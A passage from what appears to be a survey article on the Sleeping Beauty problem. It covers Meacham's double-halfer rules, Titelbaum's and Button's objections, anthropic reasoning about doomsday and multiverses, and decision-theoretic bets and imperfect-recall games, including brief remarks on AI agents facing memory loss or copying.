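If she learns that it is Tuesday, her credence is again 1/3. So by the sure-thing principle, her credence should have been 1/3 before she knew the day. Meacham's rule gives 1/2 before and 1/3 after.

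Button and colleagues aim the argument at all halfers, but it works less well against Lewis's followers. On waking, a Lewisian gives credence 1/4 to each of the two heads wakings and two tails wakings. Learning that it is Monday rules out one of each, so she keeps her credence of 1/2 when she conditionalizes, which satisfies the principle. Under Meacham's rule, the tails world keeps its full weight when one of its two wakings is ruled out, so a double-halfer has to accept the drop to 1/3.

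She can still question whether the principle applies. Sure-thing reasoning is only valid for alternatives that exclude each other. As a fact about the world, Beauty learns either "I wake on Monday" or "I wake on Tuesday", and after tails both are true. However, "today is Monday" and "today is Tuesday" exclude each other, so this reply requires her to treat the self-locating part of the news as irrelevant to the coin, which her opponents deny.

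A double-halfer also need not lose money on these changes. If she bet by her credences, she would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads, then sell it back for 33 cents once she knew the day. But, as with Yamada's repeated bets, if she decides to buy before she knows the day, she ends up with two losing tickets when the coin lands tails. If she allows for this, she will pay only 33 cents. Once she knows the day, she buys one ticket per decision and her credence is 1/3, so the price is still 33 cents. The same method gives a steady price of 50 cents for a bet that Conitzer's coins match. The objection is therefore to her beliefs, which change in a way that she can foresee and that nothing she learns seems to justify.

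### Irrelevant details

Button and colleagues also give a statistical argument. Beauty now wakes on both days, and researchers flip each of 40,000 numbered coins twice. If a coin's first flip lands heads, its number appears on her screen on one of the two days, determined by the second flip. If the first flip lands tails, its number never appears. On either day, about 10,000 numbers appear and about 30,000 do not, and about 10,000 of the hidden coins landed heads on the first flip. If a coin is picked at random and its number is not on the screen, Beauty should think it about 1/3 likely that its first flip landed heads.

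Meacham's rule also gives roughly 1/3 here. But if there is only one coin and its number does not appear, the rule gives 1/2. The other 39,999 coins are independent of the chosen one, so it is odd that they make a difference. A committed halfer can accept this as a surprising fact about evidence.

Button and colleagues answer this reply with a two-coin version. They ask Beauty for her credence that coin 1 landed heads on its first flip when its number is not showing. Meacham's rule gives 1/3 if only the number 2 shows and 3/7 if the screen is blank.

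We can derive the 3/7 by treating each coin as having three possible outcomes: tails (weight 2), "heads, shown on Monday" (weight 1) and "heads, shown on Tuesday" (weight 1). A world's weight is the product of its coins' weights. The following worlds contain a blank screen on at least one day.

| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | Tails | 4 |
| Heads, either day | Tails | 4 |
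| Tails | Heads, either day | 4 |
| Heads | Heads, same day as coin 1 | 2 |

Coin 1 landed heads in worlds with a combined weight of 6 out of 14, or 3/7. With *N* coins and a blank screen, the general formula is

3^(*N*−1) / (3^*N* − 2^(*N*−1)),

which gives 1/2 for one coin, 3/7 for two and 9/23 for three, and approaches 1/3 as *N* grows. Button and colleagues call it absurd that the presence and the absence of the number 2 should affect Beauty's credence in coin 1 by different amounts. Button and colleagues have circulated the paper as a draft since 2023. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and no double-halfer seems to have answered it in print.

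The difference can be explained, but the explanation doesn't help Meacham's rule. If both coins landed tails, the screen is blank on both days, and Meacham's rule counts that world once, while a thirder counts it twice. When the screen shows the number 2, every world that is still possible contains exactly one day that matches what Beauty sees. Halpern's theorem implies that Meacham's rule and Elga's must agree in such a case.

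Ordinary details can have the same effect as the coins. Suppose that in the original experiment the researchers hang a picture in Beauty's room at each waking, choosing at random each time from *N* equally likely pictures. She is more likely to see a given picture at least once if she wakes twice. Under Meacham's rule her credence in heads on seeing any picture is

1 / (3 − 1/*N*),

which is 0.4 for two pictures and 0.334 for a hundred. When she then learns that it is Monday, her credence becomes 1/2. With enough pictures, these are almost exactly the thirder's two answers. Meacham's rule is double-halfing only for someone whose tails wakings are exactly alike. Real people notice sounds, dreams and the weather, so the rule would make most of them thirders in practice.

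### Today's coin

Michael Titelbaum's *An Embarrassment for Double-Halfers* (2012) adds a fair coin toss on Tuesday to the original experiment. The Monday toss still decides whether Beauty wakes again, and the Tuesday toss affects nothing. When she wakes, how confident should she be that *today's* coin will land heads?

Today's coin lands heads if it is Monday and the Monday coin lands heads, or if it is Tuesday and the Tuesday coin does. For a double-halfer the first possibility has credence 1/2, since she would not be awake on Tuesday after heads. She also has a credence of 1/4 that it is Tuesday, if she divides the tails world equally between its two days, and the Tuesday coin then has an even chance of heads. So

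P(today's coin lands heads) = 1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 5/8.

A thirder gets 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. If the double-halfer divides her credence in tails unequally between Monday and Tuesday, her answer changes, but it stays above 1/2 as long as she thinks it might be Tuesday. Titelbaum imagines that the researchers let her toss the coin herself. She knows that it is fair and that nobody has tossed it yet, but she must still think it more likely to land heads than tails.

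A Lewisian halfer has the same credences on waking and also gets 5/8. But Lewis had already accepted that Beauty could be 2/3 confident that an untossed fair coin would land heads. Double-halfers rejected his view largely to avoid such a result, which is why Titelbaum directs the example at them. The Lewisian's 5/8 is also consistent with the credences she will have when she learns the day. Her credence that today's coin lands heads will be 2/3 if it is Monday and 1/2 if it is Tuesday, and the weighted average of these is 5/8. The double-halfer's credence will be 1/2 whichever day it is, so her 5/8 is another failure of the sure-thing principle.

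Pust, in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* (2023), replies that known chances do not in fact settle Beauty's credence. She can reason that today's toss is a toss of a fair coin, which gives 1/2. She can also reason from the chances for the experiment as a whole:

- With chance 1/2, she is awake for only one toss and it lands heads.
- With chance 1/4, she is awake for two tosses and only one lands heads.
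- With chance 1/4, no toss lands heads on a day when she is awake.

Today's toss is certain to land heads in the first case, has an even chance in the second if the days are equally likely, and cannot land heads in the third, so the total is again 5/8. Normally one should rely on the more specific of two descriptions, for example by preferring the death rate for smokers of one's own age to the rate for everyone. But one of these arguments concerns a toss within an experiment and the other concerns the experiment itself, and Pust argues that neither description is more specific. The arguments therefore undermine each other, and chance favours neither the thirder nor the halfer. This does not defend Lewis's 2/3, because no chance in the original experiment supports it.

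Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, objects that the second argument assumes the halfer's conclusion. The first chance it uses is the chance that the Monday coin lands heads, and a thirder denies that Beauty's credence in that should still be 1/2 once she is awake. Beauty knows she is awake today, so she knows that either the Monday coin landed tails or it is Monday. Learning that either an outcome occurred or some other uncertain claim is true makes the outcome more likely than its chance alone would suggest. On this view, waking gives Beauty inadmissible evidence about Monday's coin but not about today's. The thirder can therefore reject the argument for 5/8 and keep the one for 1/2. A double-halfer has to do the reverse, and Ackermans says none has yet justified doing so.

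Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, needs a baseline to say that waking raises Beauty's credence in tails, and uses the lucid dreamer's credence. Pust's 2012 argument against conditionalizing on indexical evidence threatens this step. Ackermans replies that we can compare a rational person who has the evidence with one who lacks it, without either having to update. Ackermans also argues that "today" refers to a whole day, not an instant, so a dreamer can already consider the proposition she accepts after waking.

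This defends the thirder but does not refute Meacham. Ackermans assumes that credences with and without self-locating evidence are related by ordinary conditional probability, which Meacham's rule denies when the evidence rules out no possible worlds. A defender of the rule can therefore reject the argument about inadmissible evidence, but she still has to explain why she thinks the fair coin in her hand is more likely to land heads than tails.

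### The Learning Principle

Meacham had objected to foreseeable changes of this kind before either Titelbaum or Conitzer published. His 2010 paper introduces the Learning Principle as a test for updating rules. A rule passes only if a person's present credence in any claim about what the world is like lies within the range of credences the rule prescribes to her successors, the people she might be a moment later, given any evidence they might have. The rule fails if every possible piece of evidence would move her credence in the same direction.

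The principle does not apply to self-locating beliefs, since a person's beliefs about the time should change as time passes. It also needs an adjustment for people who might die. Someone who will be executed if a coin lands tails has credence 1/2 in heads, but every surviving successor will be certain of heads. Meacham adds an imaginary successor in the tails world who is certain of tails, so the successors' credences in heads range from 0 to 1, which includes 1/2.

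Meacham prefers this test to Reflection, which he thinks is too strict. For example, someone can reasonably be confident about who won a card game tonight even if they know they will have forgotten the result in ten years. To exclude the effects of forgetting, he tests rules on cases in which, if the coin lands tails, Beauty is split into two people who both remember everything, instead of being woken twice.

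The thirder's answer fails this test because Beauty can know in advance exactly what she will experience after the coin toss, yet her credence in heads still falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Meacham's 2008 rule passes this test but fails in a splitting version of the black and white room, where tails puts one person in each room. As before, the subject's credence in heads falls to 1/3 whichever colour she sees.

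### Local predecessor conditionalization

In 2010 Meacham favours a rule he calls local predecessor conditionalization, which starts from the credences a person had a moment ago rather than from fixed hypothetical priors. The predecessor is the earlier self whose credences the person updates, and the rule is local because it divides credence within each world separately.

Meacham illustrates the procedure by dividing the width of a box among the possible worlds, in proportion to the predecessor's credences in them. He then divides the height of each world's strip among her successors in that world, in proportion to her credence in the positions they came from. Finally, he crosses out every part that the new evidence excludes and makes each new credence proportional to the area left.

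Suppose tails splits Beauty in two. Heads and tails each get half the width, and the tails strip contains two equal parts. She therefore has credence 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in being each of the two people after tails. Suppose she then learns that she is in room 1, where she would be after heads and where one of the two people would be after tails. The other person's quarter disappears, so

P(heads | room 1) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

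Under the revised rule, a world loses credence in proportion to the share of its positions that the evidence rules out. This also handles the black and white room case correctly. When the subject sees black, the heads worlds together lose half their credence and the tails world loses half of its own, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. The rule also gives the right answer of 1/2 for Conitzer's coins if Beauty splits in two instead of waking twice.

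Meacham compares it with a global version that rescales all the successors together and yields the thirder's answers. The table gives the credence in heads under each rule when tails splits Beauty in two.

| Rule | After the toss | On learning that she is in room 1 | On seeing either colour in the black and white room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meacham's 2008 rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Global version | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
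| Local version | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Meacham proves that the local version always satisfies the Learning Principle. He treats worlds specially because a person's successors may live at other times, and may even be other people, but can never be in another world. Beliefs about the world should therefore be stable in a way that beliefs about time and identity need not be.

But the new rule brings back Lewis's 2/3, which double-halfing was meant to avoid. It also brings back the sadistic scientists result, since a world loses most of its credence if someone there destroys most of one's duplicates. Meacham notes that this result, unlike the many brains and varied brains results, does not violate the Learning Principle.

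The original experiment, with one Beauty and a memory drug, is harder for a rule of this type. When she wakes, she does not know whether her last credences were those of Sunday night or Monday night, so she does not know which ones to update. Meacham therefore requires a mixture of the credences she would get from each starting point. On his default notion of continuity, a person's successor is the same person at the next moment. The two starting points then give the following credences.

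| Starting from | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday night | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Monday night, after tails | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any mixture gives equal credence to "heads, Monday" and "tails, Monday", and the rule requires nothing else. It allows the thirder's three equal credences, and with Elga's indifference principle added, it requires them. It rules out the double-halfer's usual waking credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, because Beauty can have credence 1/2 in heads only if she is certain that it is Monday.

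Meacham also considers a notion of continuity on which a successor is anyone whose state of mind naturally follows from one's own. After tails, Beauty on Sunday would then have two successors, one on Monday and one on Tuesday, as if she had split in two. The local rule would give her Lewis's credences in heads, 1/2 on waking and 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. Meacham does not choose between the two notions, and he still describes rules based on fixed priors as promising.

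## What the rule implies for arguments about extinction and AI

Meacham intended his 2008 rule for self-locating beliefs in general, so it also applies to anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions about the world from one's existence and place in it. The best-known example is the doomsday argument that humanity will probably die out sooner than ordinary evidence suggests.

### The doomsday argument

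Bostrom named two principles that dominate this debate. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if one were randomly drawn from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans who ever live. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, state precise versions of both and compare them with Meacham's rule. On each account, one multiplies a world's prior by a factor and then rescales:

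- **SSA:** the proportion of the world's positions that fit one's evidence
- **SIA:** the number of positions that fit one's evidence
- **Meacham's rule:** 1 if any position fits one's evidence, and 0 if none does

Suppose either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, the two totals are equally likely, and each human counts as one position. Someone then learns that she is roughly the 100 billionth human. Her credence in the smaller total, which means early extinction, changes as follows.

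| Account | Before she learns her birth rank | After she learns it |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1000/1001 |
| SIA | 1/1001 | 1/2 |
| Meacham's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |

On SSA, a random human is a thousand times more likely to have that rank if the total is smaller. On SIA, her existence first favours the larger total by a factor of a thousand, and her rank then cancels this. On Meacham's rule, her credence doesn't change, because both worlds contain a human with that rank.

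SSA also requires choosing a reference class, because observers who do not share one's evidence affect the result. Isaacs and colleagues ask whether to count pangolins, ant colonies or supercomputers. Meacham's rule and SIA both avoid this question.

But giving heads 1/2 when Beauty wakes does not by itself block the doomsday argument. Bradley defends both the argument and the halfer's answer on waking. He treats a birth rank like a ball drawn at random from an urn, so a low rank favours a small total. He treats Beauty's evidence on waking, however, like the result of a search that was bound to succeed.

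Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, also arrives at 1/2, although he is a thirder. On his version of the Principal Principle, a person's credences should match known chances when her evidence leaves her at most one position in each world. Someone who knows her birth rank meets this condition, and it follows that she should have been almost certain of a long future before she knew her rank. Thomas accepts this because he thinks having no idea of one's place in the world would be such a strange state that we should expect strange answers.

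He also points out that real doomsday arguments often start from judgments of plausibility instead of known chances. If people make those judgments while taking their own place in history for granted, they have already allowed for their birth rank and should not count it again.

Thomas finds duplicates harder to handle. Suppose early extinction means 100 billion humans, while late extinction means a million distant groups, each an exact copy of those 100 billion. People could not tell which group they were in, and Thomas concedes that they should be extremely confident of late extinction. Meacham's rule still gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, which is an advantage if one thinks exact copies should not affect the odds. But the result changes if the groups have different histories, because each group then adds another chance that someone has exactly the same evidence.

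### Detailed evidence and large populations

Suppose each of *N* observers has an independent chance *q* of having exactly one's present evidence. The probability that at least one of them has it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

Meacham's rule weights each world by this probability. The table compares a world of 100,000 observers with one of 1,000.

| Chance that a given observer has exactly this evidence | Factor in favour of the larger world |
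|---|---|
| One in a billion | 100 |
| One in a million | 95 |
| One in 10,000 | 10.5 |
| One in 10 | 1 |

SIA favours the larger world by a factor of 100 in every row. Meacham's rule gives almost the same result when the evidence is detailed, but it favours neither world when the evidence is vague, because somebody in each world is then practically certain to have that evidence.

Extra detail about a person's life does not change the doomsday result, because only one human in each world has a given birth rank, and the detail is equally likely to be true of her in both worlds. However, detail does matter when hypotheses disagree about how many planets or universes contain people like her.

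Human experience is extremely detailed. Isaacs and colleagues imagine someone reading a 410-page book of random letters, in a world that contains either one universe or 10^100 of them. They give the larger number a prior of one in a million. It is almost 10^100 times more likely that somebody reads that particular book if there are 10^100 universes than if there is one. Meacham's rule in effect requires the reader to conditionalize on the fact that somebody reads it, which makes the odds in favour of many universes about 10^94 to 1. Reading a history of the Napoleonic wars would have a similar effect, as would almost any ordinary experience.

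Detail can also help the rule. In a case that Isaacs and colleagues adapt from Ruth Weintraub, one of three people sees a red light if a coin lands heads, and two of them do if it lands tails. Seeing red seems to make tails twice as likely as heads, but on Meacham's rule it leaves the probabilities unchanged, since somebody sees red either way. Dorr and Arntzenius describe how a defender can answer such examples. If the people also differ in what they hear and remember, then tails makes it about twice as likely that someone sees red while having one particular set of other experiences. The rule then gives the right answer, but only because of incidental differences between the people.

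In 2006 Radford Neal proposed relying on such detail throughout. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning, a person conditionalizes on the fact that somebody has all of her memories and perceptions. This agrees with Meacham's rule for credences about worlds, and Dorr and Arntzenius group the two together. But Neal assumes that no two people's experiences match exactly, which makes him a thirder about any realistic Beauty, while Meacham works with wakings that are exactly alike. According to Dorr and Arntzenius, Neal thinks exact repetition is likely only in a universe with roughly 10^(10^10) observers. He proposes ignoring universes that large, which they call "patently unreasonable".

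Bostrom's standard objection to SIA, the presumptuous philosopher, therefore also applies to Meacham's rule. In this example, physicists have two equally good theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and another on which it contains a trillion times more. Before they run an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher announces that the larger universe is already a trillion times more likely. On Meacham's rule, she is right if her evidence is so detailed that it probably occurs in neither universe. If it almost certainly occurs in both, she has no reason to prefer the larger one, but the experiment may not help either, since both universes will contain observers who see each possible result.

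### Multiverses and deceived observers

Physics suggests that a universe with laws like ours would be very unlikely to permit life. Some people take this as evidence for a multiverse, because with enough universes life would probably arise somewhere. Ian Hacking and Roger White replied that other universes do not make *this* one more likely to permit life, just as many earlier dice rolls do not make this roll more likely to be a double six.

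Isaacs and colleagues test the reply on a model in which each universe is a single room with at most one occupant. There is either one room or four, and each room is equally likely to be any of four colours. Someone finds herself in a black room. The table shows how strongly her observation favours four rooms over one.

| Account | Every room has an occupant | Each room has a 1/10 chance of an occupant |
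|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1 | 3.44 |
| SIA | 4 | 4 |
| Meacham's rule | 2.73 | 3.85 |

All three accounts favour the multiverse when life is rare, but only Meacham's rule makes the strength of the evidence depend on how specific the colour is. Isaacs and colleagues therefore call the rule "hopeless" for anyone who wants to avoid confirming multiverses, and add that it has few defenders in physics or philosophy.

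They then prove that a multiverse gains support under a wide range of rules. They assume that universes are independent and have the same chance *p* of containing life, that duplicate universes provide the same evidence, and that a world gains no advantage from features that make no difference to anyone's evidence. It follows that *n* universes gain support relative to one whenever *n* is greater than 1 but less than 1/*p*.

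The case of two universes shows why. The chance that exactly one universe contains life is *p* if there is only one universe and 2*p*(1 − *p*) if there are two. The second value is larger when *p* is below 1/2. If exactly one universe contains life, the evidence there is equally likely whether or not an empty universe also exists, so it doesn't offset the support for two universes.

A further theorem extends the result to any number of universes, assuming that our evidence would not favour there being only one if every universe contained life. These theorems support Meacham's rule against the objection that it is wrong to treat fine-tuning as evidence for a multiverse, but they do not justify the rule's implication that reading a book provides enormous extra support for one.

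Large universes may also contain many deceived observers. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues consider theories on which most observers with one's evidence are Boltzmann brains or minds in artificial simulations. Someone who treats all positions in a world as equally likely must either reject such a theory or believe that they are massively deceived. The paper explores giving deceived observers a lower prior, perhaps a tenth of what others in the same world get.

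Combining this bias with SSA or SIA has odd effects. Suppose someone is about to open her eyes and knows that the wall in front of her will look red, though there is a tiny chance that trick lighting will be the cause. She is not deceived before she looks, but once she looks she is deceived if the lighting is a trick, so the bias then gives that possibility less weight. She can therefore foresee that looking will make her more confident that the lighting is normal, even though she forgets nothing.

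Dogramaci and colleagues discuss Meacham's rule only in an appendix, where they call its main idea "arguably a non-starter". One of their arguments uses three shades of a colour, pale, medium and dark, where nobody can distinguish medium from either of the others. World A contains one person, who sees medium. World B contains two, one who sees pale and one who sees dark. The person who sees pale can rule out only that she is seeing dark, while the person who sees medium can rule out nothing. On Meacham's rule both should have the same credence in A, since neither can exclude a world. But if they start from shared priors over positions and conditionalize, the person who sees pale must have the higher credence in A, because she has excluded part of B.

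This proves that ordinary conditionalization cannot always reproduce Meacham's rule, as expected, since he designed it as an alternative. His version may handle the bias better. It divides each world's credence according to priors that need not be equal, so he could give deceived positions less credence without changing the credence of any world. In the lighting example, each world contains someone who sees red, so an observer's credence in trick lighting would stay the same when she looked. The varied brains problem would remain, since a cosmology that produces every possible experience would still gain support from each new experience.

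### Does evolution show that AI is easy to build?

Some people argue that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Their main worry is a selection effect, since intelligent observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it almost never evolves anywhere else. On SIA this worry largely disappears, because our existence is evidence that we live in a universe where intelligence evolves often. On SSA more depends on the details of evolutionary history, such as whether similar abilities evolved several times independently.

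Under Meacham's rule, how strongly our evidence supports the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily depends on how detailed that evidence is. Suppose the universe has 10^15 suitable planets. If intelligence evolves easily, it appears on one planet in a thousand, or a trillion planets in all. If it is hard to evolve, it appears on one in a trillion, or about a thousand planets. Intelligence is practically certain to evolve somewhere on either hypothesis, so the fact that it evolved here favours neither. But the rule also takes into account everything else we have observed. If that evidence is very unlikely to occur on any given inhabited planet, the easy hypothesis is favoured by a factor of nearly a billion, as on SIA. This advantage disappears if the universe is so large that someone has our exact evidence even if intelligence is hard to evolve.

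Even strong support for the view that intelligence evolves easily would not show how well engineers can match a process that took billions of years and involved an enormous number of organisms.

### Bets and decision theories

An AI agent that restarts without its memories, or runs as several identical copies, is in much the same position as Beauty. What such an agent should do depends on its decision theory as well as its credences. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by its effects. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how well the agent should expect things to go given that it performs the act. That expectation takes into account what the act indicates about the agent's other choices.

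Suppose someone offers Beauty a ticket at each waking that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys at price *c*, she loses *c* after heads and gains 2(1 − *c*) after tails. Her expected gain is

½(−*c*) + ½ × 2(1 − *c*) = 1 − 3*c*/2,

so the best policy is to buy whenever the price is below 2/3 of a dollar. The table shows the price below which she will actually buy.

| | Evidential decision theory | Causal decision theory |
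|---|---|---|
| Double-halfer | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Thirder | 4/5 | 2/3 |

A double-halfer who uses evidential decision theory reasons that if she buys now, she also buys at any other waking, so she counts two tickets after tails and arrives at the best policy. A thirder who uses causal decision theory arrives at the same policy, because she counts only one ticket but gives tails a credence of 2/3. A thirder who uses evidential decision theory counts the extra waking twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings. A double-halfer who uses causal decision theory doesn't count it at all.

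Briggs (2009) develops this comparison in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* using Dutch books, sets of bets that a person will accept one by one but that guarantee a loss overall. Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. At each waking, she takes another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A small bonus makes each bet attractive. Apart from the bonuses, she loses $5 either way, because she makes the second bet twice after tails. Hitchcock has the bookie sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty so that he knows no more than she does.

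Briggs notes that this trap works only if Beauty uses causal decision theory. With evidential decision theory, she foresees losing $20 after tails and refuses the waking bet. Briggs then builds a similar trap for thirders who use evidential decision theory, and argues that halfers who use evidential decision theory and thirders who use causal decision theory are safe from Dutch books. On this view, we cannot tell from the bets alone whether Beauty's credences or her decision theory are at fault.

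In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) gives a further reason for caution. In his example, Beauty wakes three times, with no coin toss, and presses left or right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if all three times. If she uses causal decision theory and assumes that her other two choices match each other, pressing right always seems to gain her $100. She therefore presses right every time and gets $100 instead of the $200 she would get by always pressing left. Her credences don't explain the loss, since she has nothing to be uncertain about except the day and her own choices.

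Conitzer therefore concentrates on games in which each choice adds its own amount to the total and affects nothing else. He proves that a thirder who uses causal decision theory always maximizes her expected total in such games. A double-halfer who uses evidential decision theory does not always do so. Suppose a three-sided coin decides between three equally likely worlds. Beauty wakes once in a red room in the first world, once in a blue room in the second, and once in each room in the third. The colours stand for any two situations that she can tell apart. In the first two worlds, pressing left pays $3 and pressing right pays nothing. In the third, pressing right pays $2 each time she wakes and pressing left pays nothing.

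Always pressing left is best, with an expected total of $2, against $1.33 for always pressing right. But when she sees red, Meacham's rule gives her a credence of 1/2 in the world with two wakings. If she takes her choice as evidence of what she would do in the blue room, she expects $2 from pressing right and $1.50 from pressing left, so she presses right. She does the same when she sees blue. When she sees red, she counts the blue room's winnings in the world with two wakings but ignores the world where she would have woken only in the blue room.

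### Games with imperfect recall

Computer scientists study similar problems as games of imperfect recall, in which a player may forget what she knew or did earlier. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) compares three standards for a player's strategy. The strictest requires the strategy to have the best expected result, judged before the game starts. Another combines causal decision theory with "generalized thirding" and requires that the player could not gain by changing one choice while keeping the others fixed. The last combines evidential decision theory with "generalized double halving", which extends the double-halfer's way of weighing possibilities to games. It requires that she could not gain by making the same change every time she faces a given situation.

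These standards also differ in how hard it is to find a strategy that meets them. A strategy meets the causal standard exactly when it satisfies the usual mathematical conditions for a local optimum, which the best strategies must also satisfy. Finding a strategy that meets the evidential standard is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI agents and teams should judge a change of strategy by how it changes the result expected before the game, even if they can change only what they do in their current situation. One advantage is that an agent needs no beliefs about where it would be in situations its strategy never reaches. In the ticket example, the calculation uses only the coin's probabilities and the number of tickets bought, so a designer who fixes an agent's policy in advance can set the right price without deciding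 between halfing and thirding.
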